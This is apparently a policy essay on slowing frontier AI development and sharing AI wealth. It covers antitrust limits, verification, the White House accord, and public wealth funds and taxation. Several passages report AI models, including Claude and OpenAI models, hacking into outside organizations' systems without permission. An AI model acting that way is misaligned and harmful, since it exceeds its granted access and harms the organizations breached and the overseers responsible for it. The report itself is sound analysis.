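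Competition lawyers seem reluctant to support even a narrow statutory exemption from antitrust law. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected the views of a small panel of experts. Most rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries had long used safety as cover for standards that restricted competition. Another thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety within existing law, and a third preferred direct regulation to any arrangement among the companies.

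The panel preferred guidance in the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter might reassure companies that fear prosecution, but it does not stop consumers from suing, as the four in California did. A law that set the limit would protect companies much better, because each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. The competition-law problem therefore adds to the case for a common rule, which developers would also need in any model where each gains by breaking a private promise.

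### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Even a lawful agreement would fail if companies expected each other to cheat. Leicht warns that if even one major developer breaks away, almost as much risk remains. Suppose Anthropic thinks each of the other four American frontier developers is 85 percent likely to comply, independently of the others. The chance that all four comply is then 52 percent. If evaluators raised Anthropic's confidence in each to 95 percent, that chance would rise to 81 percent. In reality the decisions would not be independent, since a company that saw one rival cheat would be more likely to cheat too.

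Leicht lists several things that an agreement might limit. Each calls for different checks and leaves different loopholes:

| What the agreement limits | What evaluators could check | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability of new models | Test results at agreed stages of training | Test late, or use tests that miss some abilities |
| The compute used for research | Records of what the chips are doing | Rent other chips, or record research as customer use |
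| The staff and money devoted to new models | Payroll and budgets | Have AI agents do more of the research |

The last loophole is growing because AI already does part of the research at leading companies. Limits on compute are probably the most practical of the three, since agents need chips whatever the company calls their work. The AI Futures Project proposes this kind of limit. An evaluator with an employee's access could compare the records with what researchers say they are doing much better than an auditor who visits once a year.

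Singer says the science of verification is still young, and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Access also creates risks, because someone who can see a company's training methods can leak them. Developers might therefore let METR in but refuse inspectors chosen by a competitor.

Governments face a harder version of the same problem. The US government would not want Chinese inspectors reading Anthropic's training records, and the Chinese government would be just as wary of American inspectors at DeepSeek. Satellite images can reveal large data centers, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Counting chips would be easier, but the count would miss smuggled chips, which American export controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide.

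### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers for all AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, so the accord covers every leading American frontier developer. It asks them to set up four layers of control:

| Layer | What it does | Who does the work |
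|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | The company |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Other employees |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | An organization that partners with the company |
| Board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure that problems get fixed | Independent directors |

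The first layer's wording reflects that year's accidents. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino.

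The accord sets no limit on speed and no penalty for breaking it, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, an arrangement Karpf had argued against twelve days earlier. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83*, described the commitments as voluntary and reported the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

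Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Huang, who had opposed a slowdown, also signed. The accord probably had to leave out the speed of AI development for both him and Amodei to sign it.

The internal layers depend on executives heeding warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee might have made such warnings harder to ignore. But the accord calls for the auditor only to assess whether the controls work, and does not provide the continuous access that Amodei had offered to embedded evaluators.

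The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could spread good methods or help prepare a common rule. They could also lead to more lawsuits if the companies discussed when to release their models, because a president's signature does not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

The American government had already shown that it could restrict AI companies as well as host a signing. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. That stopped companies from selling models, but a company can keep developing its next model while it waits to sell the last one. To slow research, a government would need powers to see and limit the work companies do before release.

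### A hotline and a refusal

During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this and the administration's encouragement of further cooperation. If an American or Chinese AI agent attacked a power grid by accident, the two governments could use the hotline to explain what had happened before either retaliated.

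A hotline does not slow either side down or let it check the other's claims, and each government decides what to report. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles for decades. The hotline was still worth having, because preventing misunderstandings matters more when rivals keep competing.

The Star reported that by October 2, Trump had rejected calls for broader cooperation with China on AI safety despite the progress at the summit. The hotline and the refusal are consistent if Trump wants to keep racing while reducing the chance that an accident starts a war. But a plan like Amodei's also requires the two governments to discuss how fast they develop AI, and a hotline for reporting incidents gives them no procedure for that.

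### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation. Three of its five parts would require companies to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. These resemble the accord's controls but would be compulsory. The other two parts would restrict how fast companies develop AI, which the accord does not attempt. One is a speed limit meant to stop recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and the other would pace frontier development in general.

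Amodei still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic has also taken what he describes as first steps toward following the five principles voluntarily, and hopes to formalize them over time. This partly answers Sacks, since the company is acting without waiting for Congress, but it does not remove the commercial pressure that led Anthropic in February to drop its promise to pause.

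The six to twelve months in Amodei's September warning end between March and September 2027. Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time. The newly elected Congress meets in January, so it would have about eight months at most to pass a law and put it into effect before that period ends.

### What companies did afterwards

By December 5, twelve weeks after the first essay, companies had changed outside oversight of their work more than its pace. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions." The delay spares OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, though it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November.

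Developers kept releasing new models. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, the clearest act of restraint in the period, but it cited the model's own faults and had GPT-6.2 ready by November 23. That was less than 12 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, compared with five to nine weeks between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The gap may have grown a little, but the cancellation alone would explain that. On the day of the White House signing, OpenAI also presented a range of products for more independent AI agents. In October, Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

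However, companies had probably begun work on most of these models before September, so a cut in research that month might not affect releases until 2027.

Spending shows no sign of a slowdown. The big technology companies' capital spending rose steeply in the third quarter, though most of that quarter came before Amodei's essay. Their plans for the rest of the year remained very large, and Anthropic disclosed its own very large commitments in November. This money pays for serving customers as well as for research, so a company could keep building data centers and still slow its research by giving researchers a smaller share of the chips.

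There is also no evidence that progress slowed. METR calculated how fast OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling over most of a year, so a change in the last few weeks might not show. The AI Futures Project's November forecast made an exception for a deliberate slowdown, so its forecasters evidently did not consider the accord one.

The most useful figure would be the share of each company's compute that goes to research on more capable models, before and after September 12. Companies don't routinely publish it. Embedded evaluators could collect it if their agreements let them see the records and report what they find.

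## Using national AI wealth to fund public welfare

Supporters of a fast AI race promise Americans money as well as security. In June 2026 Trump suggested that the government might own part of the country's leading AI companies, and said this would make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

The argument for such plans has three steps. A country whose companies lead in AI will become much richer than it otherwise would. Most of the new wealth will go to the owners of capital, such as companies, chips and buildings, because AI will do work that employers now pay people to do. The state should therefore collect part of the wealth and use it for everyone. The last two steps apply even to a country that comes second in AI.

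### Before or after the win

Some people want their country to win the AI race first and share the wealth afterwards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity." If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, sharing would also come later, because companies would contribute very little until they earned more than any company ever has.

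Others would require companies to share their wealth in return for public support. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity," so the public should own half of the largest AI companies now and have enough votes to slow them down. The Trump administration made a smaller deal of this kind when it took a stake in Intel in 2025.

OpenAI is in between, because it has offered shares in advance without giving the public control. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI would lose money if it regulated the company strictly or let a Chinese rival overtake it, so a public stake could give officials a new reason to race.

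Timing matters because the bargaining power of governments and AI companies may change. Companies now need permits, electricity and public tolerance. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) warn that waiting for proof of AI's effects could rule out some policies, because if the gains go mainly to wealthy owners, those owners would have more power to block them. They suggest that Congress could pass a law now under which the government would start buying stock if capital's share of national income rose above a set level. This would cost little if AI's effects turned out to be mild, and it wouldn't depend on the winning companies choosing to share their gains.

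### The proposals of 2026

In April, OpenAI published a twelve-page paper that called for a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. The fund would own shares in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that the paper left open who would pay for the shares. OpenAI introduced the paper in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which described the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory."

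OpenAI has reportedly been more specific in private. It spent more than a year talking with the White House about donating 1 to 5 percent of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July, Altman suggested that every leading AI company should give 5 percent, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. OpenAI would then be at no disadvantage against its American rivals. At their autumn valuations, 5 percent stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth about $138 billion.

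Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes. Anthropic was "sitting it out," according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reported that Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution," or giving people assets early, to giving away cash.

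In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for more Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, and rules on how fast companies replace workers if they bind every company |
| Above historical peaks | Possibly a basic income, AI wealth funds, and taxes on AI use, consumption or capital gains |

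Anthropic is vaguest about the worst case, for which it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies." It has committed $200 million to research on promising policies (Fortune, 2026), less than 0.3 percent of what a 5 percent stake in the company was worth in November.

The accounts would build on those the federal government now opens for newborns with a $1,000 deposit. If that money grew by 5 percent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon.

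The most far-reaching proposal, a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders, would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The government would receive half of each company's stock. Companies such as Amazon would first have to separate their AI business from the rest. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

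Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that the bill bars the fund from selling its shares and doesn't explain where the 5 percent would come from. If it came from dividends, the companies would have to pay shareholders about $700 billion a year, half of it to the fund. Yet Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter.

The tax would also take shares from pension savers. Someone with $20,000 in these companies would lose about $10,000, or nearly ten years of the dividend. Most people would lose much less, because the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all shares, according to Gardels. Sanders' office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the dividend would shrink if the shares lost value.

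### What a fund could pay

A public wealth fund that owned 5 percent of companies worth a combined $20 trillion would hold $1 trillion in shares. If it paid out 3 percent of that each year, it would distribute $30 billion, or about $88 for each of 340 million residents. The table compares this with larger funds.

| Fund | Value | Annual payout | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the companies, paying 3% | $1 trillion | $30 billion | $88 |
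| Sanders' fund, paying 5% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| All of the companies, paying 3% | $20 trillion | $600 billion | $1,765 |
| Fund needed for $15,000 each, paying 3% | $170 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $15,000 |

Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. A fund with a 5 percent stake in AI companies could afford that only if the companies were worth $3,400 trillion, about 28 times the world's annual output. If the stake were 50 percent, they would still have to be worth $340 trillion. Even full state ownership of today's AI companies would therefore not replace wages.

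Altman (2021) estimated a much higher payment in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* because his proposed tax covered far more than AI. Each year, his American Equity Fund would take 2.5 percent of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of private land, in cash. Altman assumed that American companies and private land, then worth about $80 trillion, would double in value within a decade. The tax would then raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman lowered his estimate to $13,500 because the tax itself would reduce the value of the companies and land.

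A fund that kept all the shares it received would own about 22 percent of every large company after ten years. The plan relies on covering all these companies, and on an annual wealth tax that shareholders and landowners would fight.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise before anyone knows which of them will become extremely rich. What a company owes depends on its pre-tax profit as a share of world output. The paper illustrates this with the following brackets, whose dollar figures assume world output of $120 trillion a year.

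| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share owed within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $3 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $360 billion on the remaining $1.8 trillion. It would owe about $371 billion in total, or 12 percent of its profit. That would be $1,091 for each American or about $45 for each person on Earth. To pay every American $15,000 and the rest of the world nothing, a single company would need a profit of nearly $18 trillion, about 15 percent of world output.

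The clause also depends on one company earning most of the profits from AI. A single company with $6 trillion in profit would owe $971 billion, while ten companies with $600 billion each would owe only $48 billion in total. Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes the related objection that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

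O'Keefe and colleagues think that companies might sign to attract employees, win over customers or reduce the risk of harsher taxes. Signing costs a company little while large profits are unlikely, but if they became likely, the company would have more reason to try to escape the commitment. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment in 2019 and dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A contract that outsiders could enforce would be harder to abandon.

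A high rate could also discourage useful projects. Suppose a company in the top bracket considers a project that returns 20 percent before tax. Corporate tax at 25 percent would take 5 points and the clause would take 10, leaving a return of 5 percent, or 7.5 percent if the donation were tax-deductible. Many companies would turn such a project down.

### Taxing profits or owning shares

Governments would collect part of the income from any AI boom without passing new laws. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth in most of the economy, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt is 39 percent of GDP lower than it would otherwise have been. Debt still grows from 101 to about 136 percent of GDP, so the government has no surplus to distribute.

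In one scenario, productivity growth rises by a full percentage point and all the gains go to capital. Government debt ends up no lower than in a scenario where growth rises by half a point and capital and labor share the gains, because the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than wages. If AI shifts income toward owners, the current tax system will therefore fail to tax much of that income.

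Congress could raise taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, which officials already know how to collect. Or it could tax AI directly, based on the compute a company uses or the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that models process. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), such taxes would penalize the adoption of a new technology. A hospital that used AI to read scans would pay the tax even if it made no profit. Anthropic lists these taxes among its options for the worst case, where one aim might be to slow the replacement of workers.

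Some economists favor a tax on consumption, which would apply to AI fortunes when their owners spent them. Owners could postpone the tax by not spending, but a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

Dynan and colleagues give three reasons for the government to own shares instead of relying on taxes. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away a public fund. People may regard a dividend as their own income and a tax-funded payment as charity. Companies have many ways to report lower profits to the tax authorities, but they want their shareholders to do well, so a government that owned shares would benefit from the same efforts that reduce its tax revenue.

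Ownership brings other problems. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5 percent to buy shares, it would owe $45 billion in interest each year, while a 3 percent payout would give it only $30 billion to distribute. It would profit only if the shares rose in value. A fund that voted its shares could press companies to be more careful, but officials could also use it to reward their friends. A passive fund would avoid some of that abuse but give the public no say over safety.

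### Alaska and Norway

Alaska's constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may not spend. Since 1982 the fund has paid almost every resident, including children, an equal amount each year. The payment was $331 in 1984, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

A 2022 study by Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the state's dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Researchers at the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people above the poverty line each year, or roughly 2 to 3 percent of the population. These results are encouraging for small payments but are a poor guide to what people would do with an income they could live on.

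In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of Alaska's dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like any other spending, so legislators now weigh it against funding for schools and roads. Alaska's experience supports Dynan and colleagues' claim that public ownership is durable, but it also shows that the payments can shrink while the fund survives.

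Norway puts the state's oil and gas income into a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in 2025. The fund invests only abroad, and under a spending guideline the government uses about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. That would be more than $10,000 per resident, but Norway spends the money on public services and pensions instead of paying it out directly, so the fund's effect on poverty is hard to separate from that of the rest of the budget. An American fund of the same size per person would need about $121 trillion, which is roughly the world's annual economic output.

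Norway's experience also suggests that a shareholder may hesitate to act against companies it profits from. In November 2025, its parliament suspended the sovereign wealth fund's ethical rules for selling shares, pending a review. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies.

### Why AI profits are harder to collect than oil revenue

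Oil companies have to drill where the oil is. Norway taxes their profits from its waters at 78 percent, and they keep drilling because the remaining 22 percent is still worth having. An AI developer, by contrast, can assign its patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and build its next data center abroad. Its existing data centers cannot move, but they are the part of the business that others can most easily copy.

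Norway also owned its oil from the start, whereas a state that wants shares in AI companies must buy them, acquire them through taxation or receive them as a gift. Sanders' point about collective knowledge is a reasonable moral argument for sharing the profits, but accepting it would not ensure that the profits stay in the country.

Unlike oil, which keeps for decades in the ground, AI profits last only as long as a company keeps producing better models. Norway reduced its dependence on oil by buying shares in thousands of companies in other industries, whereas a fund of donated AI shares would increase a country's dependence on AI. If investors lost faith in AI, the fund would shrink just as tax revenue fell and technology workers lost their jobs. OpenAI's plan to include companies that use AI would reduce this risk.

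### Whether there will be large profits to share

American workers' share of income is falling. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. One percentage point of gross domestic income is more than $300 billion a year, over ten times what the 5 percent fund would pay out.

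AI can't explain most of the fall in workers' share, which was about 58 percent in 1970 and had declined for decades before ChatGPT. The measure also leaves out the earnings of the self-employed and counts wear and tear on equipment as part of capital's share. Data center chips that will be obsolete in six years therefore lower workers' share without making anyone rich. The figure fits the claim that gains will go to capital, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

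A tax on frontier developers' profits may raise little for some time. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported operating losses in their latest quarters, so it would raise almost nothing today. A tax paid in shares would raise money sooner because investors already value the companies highly, but that value depends on profits that may never come. The Fortune commentary adds that the government can also tax investors' gains when they sell their shares, though foreign investors mostly don't pay American tax on such sales.

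The economists Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. AI developers could probably shift at least as large a share, because software and patents are easier to move on paper than factories are.

Much of AI's benefit may never appear as profit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their inventions since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers through lower prices. A billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), many of them without paying. Competition from cheap open-weight models pushes prices down further. Lower prices benefit users in every country, including countries whose companies lost the race, but leave less profit for a public wealth fund to draw on.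 Cheaper software also doesn't replace the wages of people who lose their jobs to it.

The second and third steps of the argument therefore hold only if AI both replaces many workers and leaves a few companies able to charge high prices. If competition stays as fierce as it is now, governments would do better to tax a broad range of income or consumption than to rely on the developers' profits.

### Would sharing the wealth cost the lead?

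Opponents of these taxes can argue that a country has to win the AI race before it has any wealth to share, and that taxing its leading AI companies will help China win. Dynan and colleagues agree that higher taxes on capital reduce investment and growth. The damage is greater if other countries don't raise their taxes too, because investors can move their money abroad.

The effect depends on the size of the tax. Suppose a 5 percent donation of shares led investors to cut spending on American compute by 5 percent. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, American research would slow by about 2.5 percent. The American advantage in compute over China, which Parrack puts at 9 to 1, would fall to about 8.6 to 1. A tax that halved spending on compute would slow research by 29 percent and reduce the advantage to 4.5 to 1. This objection is therefore weak against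 Altman's 5 percent but has some force against Sanders' 50 percent.

A one-time tax on existing shares would not reduce the return on the next data center unless investors expected another such tax. Sanders' bill would give them reason to expect one, because the government would also receive part of any shares a company issued later. This would make it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares. A tax on windfall profits would instead fall mainly on the winner of the race. It would make the prize smaller, which in Gan's model gives developers less reason to race.

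Public ownership doesn't seem to stop a company from competing. State-backed institutions have invested in DeepSeek, whose models have often been close to the frontier. Governments that fear losing developers to each other could agree on a minimum tax, but the United States has so far resisted letting other countries tax its technology companies.

### Countries without a frontier developer

A national fund leaves out most of the people AI will affect. O'Keefe and colleagues note that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. They add that AI could keep poor countries from growing richer by selling goods made with cheap labor, as many have done. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose a job to a machine that runs on an American model and receive nothing from an American fund. According to Anthropic, only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection.

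Countries with savings can buy shares in companies that profit from AI. Norway has no frontier developer, but its sovereign wealth fund owns part of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so it could profit if American developers win the race. Countries with less money can tax what their residents spend on AI services. This is easier through a general tax on goods and services than through a tax aimed at large digital companies. Canada dropped a tax of the second kind in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

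The Windfall Clause is the only one of these proposals designed to pay people everywhere. The $371 billion in the example would come to about $460 a year for each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, raising their incomes by at least 40 percent. The same money would make little difference to most Americans if it went to them instead. But if a government had subsidized its developers to win the race, its voters would expect to be paid first.
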